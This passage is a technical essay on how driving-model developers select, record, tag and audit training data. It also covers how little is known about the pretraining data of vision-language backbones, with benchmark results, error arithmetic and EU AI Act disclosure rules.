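| Side road to main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

The largest increases in examples cut the error by about a third for the lane change and a quarter for joining the main road. The reduction for the lane change took 16,864 more examples, less than 1 per cent of the set. According to the curve Zheng and colleagues fitted to the overall error, adding that many random examples would reduce the overall error by less than 0.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because the curve describes an average over all kinds of driving, but the gap is so large that targeted examples probably reduce the error more than random ones for these two types.

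Zheng and colleagues measured these gains only against recordings, without letting the model drive. They also give no results for the other 21 types, some of which must have lost examples because the total stayed constant.

A later test from Xiaomi, *DriveFoundry*, suggests that the number of selected clips is a poor guide to what a network learns from them. It gave two versions of a model the same 20,000 new examples for each of two situations, roadworks that block the lane and a broken-down vehicle ahead. One version had an extra step for working out causes, such as whether the vehicle ahead had broken down or was queuing. That version passed 73.5 per cent of the 200 test clips with stationary vehicles, against 45.5 per cent for the other. For roadworks the figures were 84.5 and 60.5 per cent. Because both versions had the same data, the test measures the effect of the extra step, not of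 data selection.

### A training mix that no longer reflects the road

Half of Xiaomi's new examples showed the target situation, and half showed something that looked similar, such as a barrier beside the lane instead of across it. This is a sensible way to teach a model the difference, but the proportions don't match those on real roads.

The umbrella example shows how far the training mix can drift from real driving. If the cars average 36 km/h, a 20-second clip covers 200 metres, and the fleet's billion kilometres would make 5 billion clips. The 1,000 umbrella events are one clip in 5 million. If the developer weights the 600 saved clips to make up 1 per cent of training, the event is 50,000 times as common in training as on the road, and the network may start braking for umbrellas on the pavement.

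A skewed training set can be appropriate, and Hawkins calls for one, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often the car will brake unnecessarily. That estimate requires a sample in which each clip's chance of selection is known. If every clip had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being selected, each clip in the sample represents about 1,000 like it. For triggered clips that chance is unknown, and for the fully covered pedestrian it may be zero.

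### Keeping a record of the selection

Triggers and weights exist as files and numbers, so a developer can store every version of them. An entry for the umbrella trigger might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger text and version | Person with umbrella, version 3 | Why the clip exists |
| Version of the detector in the car | Detector 12 | Which blind spots the trigger had |
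| Where, when and how far cars drove with the trigger on | 1 billion km, all regions, one year | Whether 600 clips is many or few |
| Upload limit | Five clips per car per day | Whether busy days lost clips |
| Labelling software and human corrections | Labeller 7, 40 clips corrected | Which labels to redo after an error |
| Weight in each training run | 1 per cent of examples | How much the clips counted |
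| Resulting model | Release 8 | Which cars on the road the data affected |

Parts of such a record already exist. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues designed software that stores each clip with the triggers that were active at the time. *DriveFoundry* describes records that include origin, time range, confidence and version. Xu and colleagues recommend version trees that link subsets of data to saved versions of the model, so an engineer can trace an improvement or a new fault to the data behind it.

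Without the record, the clip counts are hard to interpret. Suppose the fleet drives another billion kilometres the next year and uploads 900 umbrella clips instead of 600. If a new detector raised the trigger's recall from 60 to 90 per cent, the hazard is as common as before. If the recall stayed the same, the hazard has become 50 per cent more common. An engineer who doesn't know which detector the cars ran can't tell these cases apart. Likewise, a dataset may contain no snow because the cars met none or because nobody wrote a trigger for it.

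A developer could also connect the triggers to the operating domain. Reis, Henle and colleagues propose giving the cars a target for the dataset and a running estimate of what it already contains, so that a car saves a scene only if it brings the dataset closer to the target. The taxi's developer could use its 165 cells as the target, and cars would stop sending heavy-rain crossings once that cell was full. Current novelty triggers mostly use a reference fixed at the last training run, so they can keep sending scenes the developer already has plenty of. The proposal is a mathematical model so far, and Reis and colleagues leave most of the building and testing to future work.

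Even a complete record would restore only part of the link to the operating domain. A clip saved by a "pedestrian in rain" trigger is labelled with that condition, although the detector may have been wrong. A clip from a takeover or a silent-running disagreement is labelled only as a case where a human and a model differed, so somebody has to search the stored recordings to work out the weather, light and road type.

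## Can the conditions covered by unlabelled driving logs be worked out afterwards?

A developer can still try to sort clips without condition labels into the taxi's grid of road type, weather, light and speed. Some conditions can be worked out from where and when the car was driving, and the developer has to search the recordings for the rest. The sorting covers only the clips that the cars kept, because the developer can't search footage that a trigger discarded.

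### Position, time and archives

A log normally holds the car's position, speed and clock time, which settle three of the grid's four dimensions without anyone opening a video. Matching the position to a map gives the road type, and the log gives the speed directly. For light, an engineer can calculate the sun's height above the horizon, h:

sin h = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator on that date), and H is the angle the sun has moved since solar noon, at 15 degrees an hour. At 17:30 on 7 November in Hamburg, h is about −8 degrees. Civil twilight ends when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, so a clip from that moment counts as night. The calculation is almost exact, but it gives only the sun's position, so it would miss the darkness inside a tunnel at noon.

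Weather is harder to work out afterwards. The developer can look up records from the nearest weather station or the rain radar for that minute, but a shower may fall on one district and not the next, and a street stays wet after the rain stops. Maps also go out of date, and few show temporary roadworks.

These joins take little compute and work on any number of clips. However, the taxi's developer needs clips in which a pedestrian crosses the road, and no combination of position, time and weather records can identify those.

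### Searching the recordings for events

One way to find events in a recording is to write rules over tracks, the lists of positions over time that software produces for every car, cyclist and pedestrian. A rule might be "a pedestrian's track crosses the lane ahead of the car". People can read and check such a rule, but the tracker's mistakes carry over into its results.

Embeddings allow a looser search. A model trained on pictures paired with captions, such as CLIP, turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a picture's embedding is close to that of a sentence that describes it. The developer computes embeddings for every clip once, types "pedestrian crossing in heavy rain", and ranks the clips by how close their embeddings are to that of the phrase. This is fast even on huge archives, but it produces a ranking whether or not any clip matches, so somebody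 has to choose how close a clip must be to count as a match.

The developer can also tag each clip by asking a VLM about it, for example whether it is raining. Finally, a large language model can translate a description into a short program that combines many ready-made rules, and the developer runs that program over the tracks.

In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026) built the main public benchmark for comparing most of these methods. They used 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, and wrote 28 basic functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "in the same lane". A language model combined these into scenarios and described each one in words. About 70 per cent of its scenarios were usable, and people spent 200 hours checking and correcting them. The benchmark has 10,000 pairs of a description and a recording. In 2,000 of the automatically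 generated pairs, the described event does not occur.

Argoverse's *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement* asks entrants to decide, for each pair of driving log and description, whether the described event occurs, find when it starts and ends, and track the objects involved. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100. It is the square root of the product of detection accuracy (finding the right objects) and association accuracy (following the same object over time), averaged over 19 tolerances for error in the objects' positions. It counts only the moments when the description holds.

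| Method tested by Davidson and colleagues | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Compare embeddings of each object's picture with the description | 17.2 |
| Keep every object of the right type, ignoring the rest of the description | 19.2 |
| Have a VLM caption each object, then compare the texts | 20.2 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and the map | 37.2 |
| Have a language model write a program from the basic functions (RefProg) | 50.1 |
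| The same, with human-checked tracks instead of software's | 64.8 |

Embedding search did worse than a method that ignored most of the description. Davidson and colleagues explain that the picture shows only one object at one moment, so the embedding contains nothing about what the object did next or what else was nearby. This matters much less for a lasting condition such as snow, which a single frame usually shows. The gap between 50.1 and 64.8 comes from tracking errors alone. The comparison also favours RefProg, because the basic functions it uses had generated most of the benchmark's scenarios.

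### The best results so far

According to the *RefAV* project page, the best entry in 2025 scored 53.38, compared with 50.15 for RefProg. In 2026 the winning team, HYU_OASIS, scored 38.50. But RefProg also scored lower that year, at 26.27, according to a table reproduced in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), so the two years' scores are not comparable. The winner's lead over RefProg grew from about 3 points to 12.

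For a coverage record, the exact position of a pedestrian hardly matters. The developer needs to know whether the event occurs in the clip, which the challenge measures with log balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of clips with the event that the system finds + share of clips without it that the system rejects)

A system that flags every clip, or none, gets 50 per cent. The 2025 winner got 66.34 per cent, less than RefProg's 68.31, so better tracking scores had not led to better flagging of clips. In 2026 the team MTL had the highest figure among the leading teams, 80.75 per cent.

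Much of the progress came from adding functions for things the basic ones didn't cover. RefProg failed on descriptions that mention weather or lighting because it had no functions for them. Argoverse 2 has no weather labels either, so Davidson and colleagues had people label weather and light in part of the data. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, added functions that ask a VLM about conditions such as rain, road surface and traffic lights. Together with rules that tolerate tracking errors better, these functions raised their validation score from 24.04 to 31.46, the largest gain of any step. For weather, the VLM sees one front-camera image per recording, which is reasonable for a 15-second recording but would fail on a long drive. Cao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the weather function alone.

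Search programs also fail in ways that can distort a coverage record. Davidson and colleagues found that language models reverse relations, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car finds cars in front of bicycles. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (2025) describes that year's runner-up entry, which used more careful instructions to address this and re-prompted the model with the error message whenever its code failed. Cao and colleagues found programs with thresholds so strict that nothing passed, which would make a full cell in a coverage record look empty. Their system runs each program on real recordings, summarises the results and lets the language model correct the program. They also forbid the model to swap similar words, such as "stopped" and "parked" or "passing" and "overtaking", when it rephrases a description, because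 their meanings differ.

Deng and colleagues used a VLM to check each program's results and discarded any in which the VLM did not detect the event. Their system scored slightly higher than RefProg on HOTA-Temporal (27.91) but lower on log balanced accuracy (69.32 against 70.46). The two systems differ in other ways, so the check may not have caused these differences. However, the check can only remove results, so it cannot recover clips the program missed.

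Scale is another obstacle. The benchmark has about 4.2 hours of driving, while the planning dataset for Waymo's EMMA has about 48,000 times as much. In the 2025 preprint of *RefAV*, Davidson and colleagues called their method too slow for real-world use, though developers can run it on many recordings in parallel.

NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests video search. Entrants get about 2,000 descriptions of events and their causes, and more than 600 videos to rank. Final results are due on 29 November 2026. If R videos match a description, the main score is the share of them that appear in the first R results. This score is undefined when R is zero, so it cannot measure whether a system recognises that a condition is missing, which is the most important thing to get right in a coverage record.

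### Deriving the domain from the data

All these searches begin with a condition that somebody has named. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the recordings instead. Their method, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), treats each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and altitude. Each recorded point a gets a bell-shaped zone of influence. For any other situation x, the affinity to that point is

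αₐ(x) = exp(−½ × the sum, over all measurements k, of ((xₖ − aₖ) / wₐₖ)²)

where wₐₖ is the width of the zone along measurement k. The affinity is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method sets the widths from the distances between neighbouring points, so zones are wide where recordings are dense and narrow around isolated ones. It then combines the affinities of all the points:

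α(x) = 1 − the product, over all a, of (1 − αₐ(x))

Two points that each give an affinity of 0.6 together give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A situation belongs to the domain if its affinity α(x) reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold from held-back recordings, so that only a chosen share of them (10 per cent in the main test) should fall outside the domain. If engineers know of situations that do not belong, the method shrinks the nearby zones until those situations have a low affinity.

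Christensen and colleagues tested this on artificial domains with known shapes and on data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded points. More than 99 per cent of the test situations that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it found only 59 per cent of the situations in the first domain and 46 per cent of those in the second, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either.

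The approach has not been tried on driving logs, and three obstacles remain. First, people still choose the measurements beforehand, so the method can find which combinations of speed and rainfall occur, but not that umbrellas matter if nothing measures them. Second, it assumes continuous numbers, but road type is a category. Third, it was fragile with more measurements. On a sparse artificial domain with five measurements, the derived region at a fixed threshold overlapped the true one by at most 2.9 per cent with the default widths, and by up to 59.1 per cent with another setting.

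The deeper difficulty is that deriving the operating domain from the log is circular, because the log then covers the domain almost by definition. If the fleet never drove in snow, the derived domain excludes snow and the developer sees no gap. Christensen and colleagues say their region shows where data are dense, whether or not those conditions are safe, and they want it to support expert definitions instead of replacing them. For the taxi, the region would be most useful as a description of the recorded conditions, to compare with an independently stated domain.

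### When most hits are false

Tagging errors matter most for rare conditions. Suppose a developer has a million clips, and 0.1 per cent of them show a certain condition. The tagger flags 80 per cent of the clips that show the condition (its *sensitivity*) and leaves unflagged 99.5 per cent of those that don't (its *specificity*).

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
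| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 hits, or about 14 per cent, are real. The tagger wrongly flags only one in 200 of the clips without the condition, but most hits are still false because those clips outnumber the clips with it by 999 to 1.

The developer can correct the count. Write q for the share of clips flagged, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and p for the true share. Flagged clips are either real cases or false alarms, so

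q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

which gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With q = 0.5795 per cent, the formula correctly returns 0.1 per cent. But if the true specificity is 99.6 per cent, the same 5,795 hits mean that 0.23 per cent of the clips show the condition, more than twice as many. If it is 99.4 per cent, the answer is slightly below zero, because the expected number of false alarms is greater than the number of hits.

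To use the formula, the developer needs a hand-checked sample of clips with the condition, to measure sensitivity, and another of clips without it, to measure specificity. The first can be small. With 100 real cases, sensitivity comes out at 80 per cent give or take 8 points, and that error changes the estimate of p by only about a tenth. The second must be much larger. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points takes about 19,000 clips, and even then the estimate of p could lie anywhere from zero to 0.23 per cent. Estimating p to within a fifth would take about 750,000 clips, three-quarters of the archive. Both samples must also resemble the archive, because a tagger may do much worse on wet night-time images than on the daytime ones used to check it.

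Checking the hits takes far less work. If people look at 300 randomly chosen hits and find that 14 per cent are real, the hits include between about 570 and 1,030 real clips, with 95 per cent confidence. Even the low end exceeds the 200 per cell that the taxi's developer wanted, so no estimate of specificity is needed. People could even watch all 5,795 hits in about 32 hours, at 20 seconds each. Counting the missed clips would still take a lot of work, since only about one unflagged clip in 5,000 is real.

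Without such a check, tagging can hide the gap that the classical grid was meant to reveal. The taxi's developer had 99,000 clips, of which 35 showed a pedestrian crossing an urban main road at night in heavy rain while the vehicle was travelling at 30 to 60 km/h. A tagger with the same error rates, searching for that combination of conditions, would flag about 28 of them and 495 clips that didn't match. The cell would appear to hold 523 clips and pass the minimum of 200.

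Joining position and time first takes little compute and reduces false hits, because it discards clips that cannot qualify before the tagger runs. Suppose 5,000 of the clips come from urban main roads at night. If the developer runs the tagger only on these, it flags the same 28 real clips and about 25 false ones, so more than half the hits are real.

Systems that search for complex events are much less accurate than this hypothetical tagger, which has a balanced accuracy of 89.75 per cent. If a system had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80.75 per cent each, in line with the best log balanced accuracy in the 2026 challenge, only about one hit in 240 would be real for an event present in 0.1 per cent of clips. However, the benchmark's descriptions are harder to detect than "heavy rain", and the split between misses and false alarms cannot be worked out from the score.

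### Conditions nobody described

Even a perfect tagger would find only what someone asked for. In RefAV, the vocabulary limits the search. Its basic functions follow a list of scenarios from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark, and in an illustration of how the scenarios were created, "oncoming ambulance" drops out because Argoverse 2 has no label for ambulances. Davidson and colleagues knew that their functions would miss interesting behaviour, so they also watched every video in the validation and test sets. One of their examples, which an engineer elsewhere would be unlikely to write a query for, is the "Pittsburgh left", an illegal but locally common turn in front of oncoming traffic as it is about to move off.

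Cao and colleagues looked for missing functions by having a language model group all the benchmark's descriptions. This is sensible, but it can only reveal gaps in what people had already written down. Developers can also group the clips by their embeddings and look through the groups without a query. This may reveal an unexpected cluster of pedestrians with umbrellas, but only if the embedding separates them from other pedestrians and somebody notices what the clips have in common.

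### Clips in the log and clips in the model

Even if a count of the clips in the archive is correct, the model may have learned little from them. The developer may have used only one frame from each recording, given rainy clips a low weight in training, or trained on incorrect automatic labels. Searching the training set instead of the whole log, and accounting for the weight given to each clip, removes part of this uncertainty. But even a clip used in training may have had almost no effect on the model's parameters.

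The direct way to test whether the model learned from the heavy-rain crossings is to train it with and without them and compare the two versions in heavy rain. Testing the taxi's grid this way would take up to 165 more training runs, and each might produce a model that differs from the original only by chance. Nobody is likely to do this for a large driving model. The count therefore supports only the claim that the model had the opportunity to learn, which is all a classical grid supported.

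### Empty cells

The best argument for reconstructing a record of the conditions is that missing conditions are easier to interpret than recorded ones. If the logs contain no clips of heavy-rain crossings, the network can't have learned from any, whereas it may or may not have learned something from two hundred of them. Rabe's support function, which links scenarios to recordings, could reveal missing conditions from tags that software added years after the drive.

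False alarms weaken this defence, because the tagger flags clips even for an empty cell. In the taxi's archive it would flag about 495 clips for a condition that never occurred. However, if people check 300 of them, which takes 100 minutes of viewing, and find no real case, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the hits are real. That leaves at most about five real clips among the hits and, if the tagger catches 80 per cent of real cases, perhaps six in the whole archive, far fewer than 200.

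The 80 per cent figure for the tagger's sensitivity is the weak point, because sensitivity can't be measured on an archive with no real cases. A tagger that cannot detect the condition would also find no cases, even if the archive contained some. To test the tagger, the developer can stage the situation on a test track, with an actor crossing under sprinklers at night, and count how many of those clips it flags. If a search program returns nothing, the developer should first loosen its thresholds and run it again.

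Wrongly marking a cell as full is also the worse mistake, because nobody then goes out to record the missing crossings. Wrongly marking a cell as empty only leads the developer to send cars out on a few unnecessary rainy nights. The 100 minutes are therefore best used first on the cells that appear to pass.

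## Can anyone know what a vision-language model saw before it learned to drive?

A developer can search only the logs it holds. A driving system that began as a general vision-language model (VLM) has also learned from pictures, videos and text that another company gathered, much of it from the internet, before anyone chose an operating domain. The developer doesn't have this material and so can't tag it.

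### What pretraining is supposed to add

Developers accept this because driving logs contain few examples of the situations that worry them most. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, argues that no finite driving dataset can represent every rare situation, so the model needs the general knowledge it gained before it learned to drive. Waymo's example was the burning vehicle. Understanding AI uses a police officer directing traffic round a crash, where the car has to read hand signals and guess what the other drivers will do. A fleet may record few such officers, but the internet has many pictures of them.

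The evidence for these rare cases is mostly pictures. Hwang and colleagues show EMMA slowing for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels, and obeying a traffic controller at a junction. The pictures don't show what a version without Gemini's pretraining would have done. Waymo's human drivers presumably brake for small animals too, so EMMA may have learned this from the driving data.

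The measured gains from pretraining are small. Starting from Gemini's weights cut EMMA's average path error on nuScenes by 5 centimetres, from 0.37 metres to 0.32. In the same comparison, Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion and no camera images, scored 0.35. EMMA therefore did worse than Ego-MLP without pretraining and only 3 centimetres better with it.

Hwang and colleagues also tested EMMA with two Google models, PaLI and Gemini, as its backbone, the pretrained model it is built on. On an internal Waymo benchmark, EMMA's path was off by 0.797 metres after five seconds with PaLI and by 0.681 with Gemini. Extra pretraining on Waymo's own recordings reduced the errors to 0.680 and 0.610 metres, respectively. The gap between the backbones shrank from 15 to 10 per cent, which suggests that general pretraining matters less as driving data grow.

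Most of the published gains for NVIDIA's models do not isolate the effect of the backbone. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12 per cent better planning in difficult cases and 35 per cent fewer departures from the road in simulation, compared with a model that outputs a path without reasoning in words. LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, tests the backbone more directly. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason answered 66.2 per cent correctly, against 62.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model from Alibaba. The test has 500 questions about 100 clips, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), so the difference is 20 answers and could well be due to chance.

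General pretraining also leaves out some things a car needs. When the Qwen team froze their VLM and trained only an added component for 3D perception, the results were limited, and they concluded that the pretrained model did not directly provide enough 3D structure. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that language generally improves planning scores on nuScenes, most clearly in common cases. Its effect in rare and complex cases is still under investigation, so the evidence is weakest for the rare situations that are the reason to use pretraining.

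### The models underneath

EMMA started from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1. In its 2023 technical report on Gemini, Google says the pretraining data included web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, but doesn't list the sources. Waymo, whose current driving VLM also draws on Gemini, doesn't say what Gemini was trained on either. Waymo and Google share a parent company, so Waymo's engineers may be able to find out more than an outside licensee could.

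NVIDIA's chain of base models is longer. *Alpamayo-R1* builds on Cosmos-Reason. *Cosmos-Reason1* (Azzolini, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, the smaller of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. *BADAS-3.0* (2026), a paper on driving with a single camera, lists the backbones of later versions as Cosmos-Reason2 for Alpamayo 1.5, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner for Alpamayo 2 Super, and Cosmos 3 Edge for the 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge. If Edge is the compact model that NVIDIA plans to distil from Super, the network in the car depends on two undocumented training histories, those of its own backbone and its teacher.

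*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the reasoner was trained on about 24.2 million samples, 22.0 million of them for pretraining, and sorts them by medium and by skill, such as reading text in images or writing captions. A carmaker can therefore tell roughly how much of the data was for captioning, but not how many of the images showed a road. The reasoner was almost certainly built on an earlier model with its own training data, because 22 million samples are far too few to teach language to a model with about 32 billion parameters.

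| Driving model | Backbone | What outsiders can learn about the data |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA, Waymo's driving VLM | Gemini | Broad kinds of material |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Cosmos-Reason | 3.7 million question-and-answer samples, 24,700 of them on driving videos; little about the layer below |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner | Samples per medium and skill; total hours of driving |
| Impromptu-VLA | Qwen2.5-VL | For the backbone, about 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image), described by kind |
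| Qwen-Drive | Qwen3.5-4B | Names of 24 public driving datasets |

The Qwen team's list is the most useful entry because a carmaker can inspect those datasets. But *Qwen-Drive-1.0* breaks down the filtered driving samples by input format, such as single or multiple cameras, rather than by weather or country. The list also covers only the driving data, which came after the backbone's own training.

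Labels also pass on some of what other models learned. One Qwen model rewrote the questions and answers from the public datasets, and another compared the rewritten answers with the originals and kept 3.09 million of the 5.53 million samples. Cosmos-Reason's training data included reasoning that NVIDIA had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Even a complete list of a model's datasets would omit the data used to train the other models that helped produce them.

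### What a safety argument loses

A developer could show what a classical dataset left out. That is still possible for the top layer of a vision-language model's training data, the driving data. nuScenes contains recordings from Boston and Singapore, so a developer in Hamburg knows that Qwen-Drive's training data includes left-hand traffic. The Qwen team also discloses another 30,000 examples from Chinese roads. *DriveRX* (2025) notes that DriveLM, one of the 24 datasets, draws on both nuScenes and the CARLA simulator.

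The same developer can't rule out that the backbone saw Japanese stop signs, which are red triangles pointing down and look much like the European give-way sign. Nor can it rule out that the backbone saw car chases from films, or video games in which running over a pedestrian carries no penalty.

Such material isn't necessarily harmful. A model that has seen many countries' signs may cope better with a damaged one, and fine-tuning on German roads will probably teach it what the common signs mean. The risk lies in situations that the fine-tuning data hardly cover, because there the model relies on its pretraining and the developer depends most on undocumented data.

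Fine-tuning can also erase general knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, the Qwen team made general-purpose material 26 per cent of the data for the stage that adapts the VLM. An adapted model may fail to recognise a burning car even if its backbone can. If a self-driving car heads towards such a fire, pretraining may never have contained similar scenes, fine-tuning may have erased what the model learned from them, or the model may have recognised the fire and planned badly anyway. An engineer can test for the last two by showing the same pictures to the backbone and the adapted model. If the backbone also fails, it may never have seen a burning car, or it may have seen thousands without learning from them, and only the provider could check.

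### Test scenes the model has met before

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data, and it inflates benchmark scores. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no agreed definition and traces the problem through pretraining, fine-tuning and use after release. Driving benchmarks are vulnerable at the pretraining stage because researchers have reproduced nuScenes images in papers and on websites for years. But an image doesn't show where the car went next, so leaks probably help a model less with path planning than with questions whose answers appear beside the image.

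A developer who uses only the training portions of public datasets, as the Qwen team did, can still train on images from somebody else's test. *DriveRX* explains that DriveBench, a reliability test for driving VLMs, takes its frames from the training portion of DriveLM. The Qwen team sampled about a fifth of each public source, including DriveLM, so their model may well have seen some of DriveBench's frames.

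*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes a way to detect, without access to the training data, whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test items. Researchers alter the items so that the correct answers change, then compare scores. In a driving benchmark, they might turn a red light green, which changes the right answer from "stop" to "go". A model that memorised the original should do worse on the altered version, while one that understands the scene should do about equally well on both. The method identified models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated, even with reworded questions. But they used general benchmarks and contaminated the models by fine-tuning. A test scene that a model saw only once among billions of images would be harder to detect.

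Researchers can also measure memorisation by comparing a model with one that did not train on the same pictures, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes for models like CLIP. Some of these models memorise objects in their training pictures that are missing from the captions, and the comparison helps separate this from good guessing. A carmaker can't do this for Gemini because it has neither the training pictures nor a version of Gemini trained without them.

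### Answers without the picture

Some driving benchmarks would be poor evidence even if none of their test data had leaked into training, because a model can pass them without using the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench to test this. It compares how 12 VLMs answer driving questions with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways (such as fog, darkness or a failed camera), and with no image. The models often answered about as well without an image as with one.

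The questions are part of the explanation. In DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, 78.6 per cent of the correct answers are "Going Straight", so a model that always picks it looks competent. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the options and dropped scenes that need several frames to understand. They favoured scenes that OpenAI's GPT-4o could interpret, which may raise the scores of similar models. The written answers were also a problem, because the language models that graded them tended to reward plausible text.

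*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) collects similar results. On NuScenes-QA, a model can reach 53.4 per cent from the question alone. On TUMTraffic-VideoQA, models got 71 per cent with no visual input and 81 per cent with 11 frames. The frames added only 10 points, so a safety case that cites the 81 per cent without the 71 would mislead its reader.

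Planning has the same weakness. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA without the camera image, giving it only the car's recent motion and other text. On nuScenes recordings, its path error rose by 7.1 per cent, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next, its safety score fell by 14.6 per cent. In one case, the model braked for a stationary car only when it had the image.

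So the model did use the images, though the simulator's score is only a rough guide to how well. The car crashed in 76.6 per cent of scenarios even with a normal image. A very blurred image gave a worse score than no image (1.066 against 1.328), while shuffling large blocks of the encoded image raised the score above the normal 1.555. He et al. suspect that the scrambled scene made the model more cautious. They tested only one model, but the blind run takes little extra work, and any developer could report its score beside the normal one.

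### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Cars are exempt from Article 10, but that exemption doesn't remove this duty, which falls on the model's provider. The European Commission issued the template for the summary in July 2025, and providers of models already on the market by 2 August of that year, including Qwen2.5-VL, have until August 2027 to publish one.

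The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies the model and gives the size of the data for each medium in broad bands. The bands for images are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and more than 1 billion. In the second, the provider describes the sources: public datasets, licensed or other private data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' objections to the use of their work and removed illegal content.

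The summary gives little detail. A large provider has to list only the top 10 per cent of the websites it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. It has to name a public dataset only if that set exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data used in the same medium. The nuScenes benchmark has about 1.4 million camera images, so if size means the number of images, a provider that used more than about 47 million public images could train on nuScenes without naming it. Lawmakers mainly wanted to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a list of websites helps with that, but a carmaker can't use it to find out how many of the images show roads in fog.

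Another duty in the same article, more useful to carmakers, requires providers to tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they curated it. But models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a carmaker that downloads an open model may receive less documentation than one that pays for a closed model.

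### Open data and attribution

A carmaker could instead choose a backbone whose training data are public and run its own weather and road taggers over them. Few such models exist, and some that come close have a closed component. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI published the image datasets it had collected for its Molmo models, but the released models used an OpenAI image encoder whose training data are not public, though the institute pointed to an open replacement.

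With the data in hand, a developer could also ask which examples shaped a particular behaviour. Instead of retraining the model without those examples, it could use *influence functions*, which estimate the answer from a single trained model:

influence(z, t) ≈ −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and t is a test scene, such as the burning car. The gradient g(z) gives the direction in which z pushes the model's weights, g(t) does the same for t, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. A negative result means that giving z more weight in training would reduce the error on t.

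For a model with 34 billion parameters, H has about 10²¹ entries, so nobody can compute it exactly. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used approximations to apply the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, and searched only part of the training data. Computing g(z) takes about as much computation as training on z once. For the 24.4 million planning examples behind EMMA, this amounts to one more pass through the data, which Waymo could manage. A model typically sees a web-scale corpus only about once, so computing g(z) for the whole corpus would take nearly as much computation as the original pretraining.

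A developer can store gradients and reuse them for many questions. If each is compressed to 65,536 four-byte numbers, the planning set needs about 6.4 terabytes and a billion images need about 260. A large provider could store that much, but a carmaker that licenses only the weights has no z to put into the formula. The answers are also approximate, and for a broad ability like recognising fire they might include thousands of pictures that each contributed a little.

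### Probing the finished model

A carmaker can use behavioural probing without the provider's cooperation. It can place a Japanese stop sign in a German street scene and see whether the model stops, or swap the side of the road that oncoming cars use. Such probes can reveal an unwanted influence that somebody suspected, but they can't show that no others exist.

A simpler precaution against contamination is to test on recordings made after the provider fixed the backbone's weights. Those clips can't have been in its pretraining data, and a fleet records new ones every day. The test is still less independent than assessors would like, because the pretraining data may include photographs of the same streets. The developer controls any later fine-tuning, so it is responsible for keeping the new clips out of it.

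### Human drivers also have an undocumented past

Some argue that a missing inventory of pretraining data shouldn't count against a driving model, because examiners pass human drivers without a record of what they have seen. A learner arrives at the driving test with about two decades of experience, including car chases in films and perhaps a childhood in a country that drives on the other side, and the examiner watches for less than an hour.

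The comparison with human learners is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full inventory of the training data, which wouldn't prove competence anyway, but it is a weaker defence of short tests. A driving examiner can rely on much that people have in common. A learner who couldn't see the road would say so, whereas Xie and colleagues found that VLMs mention a damaged image only when someone asks about it directly. Insurers and road authorities have also counted human crashes for generations, while a newly trained model has no crash record.

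A model's errors also affect more cars. A person who misreads an unusual sign endangers the traffic around one car, whereas the same flaw in a model is present in every car that runs the software. An examiner who knew that 100,000 identical drivers would follow a learner onto the road would presumably want to test that learner for more than an hour.

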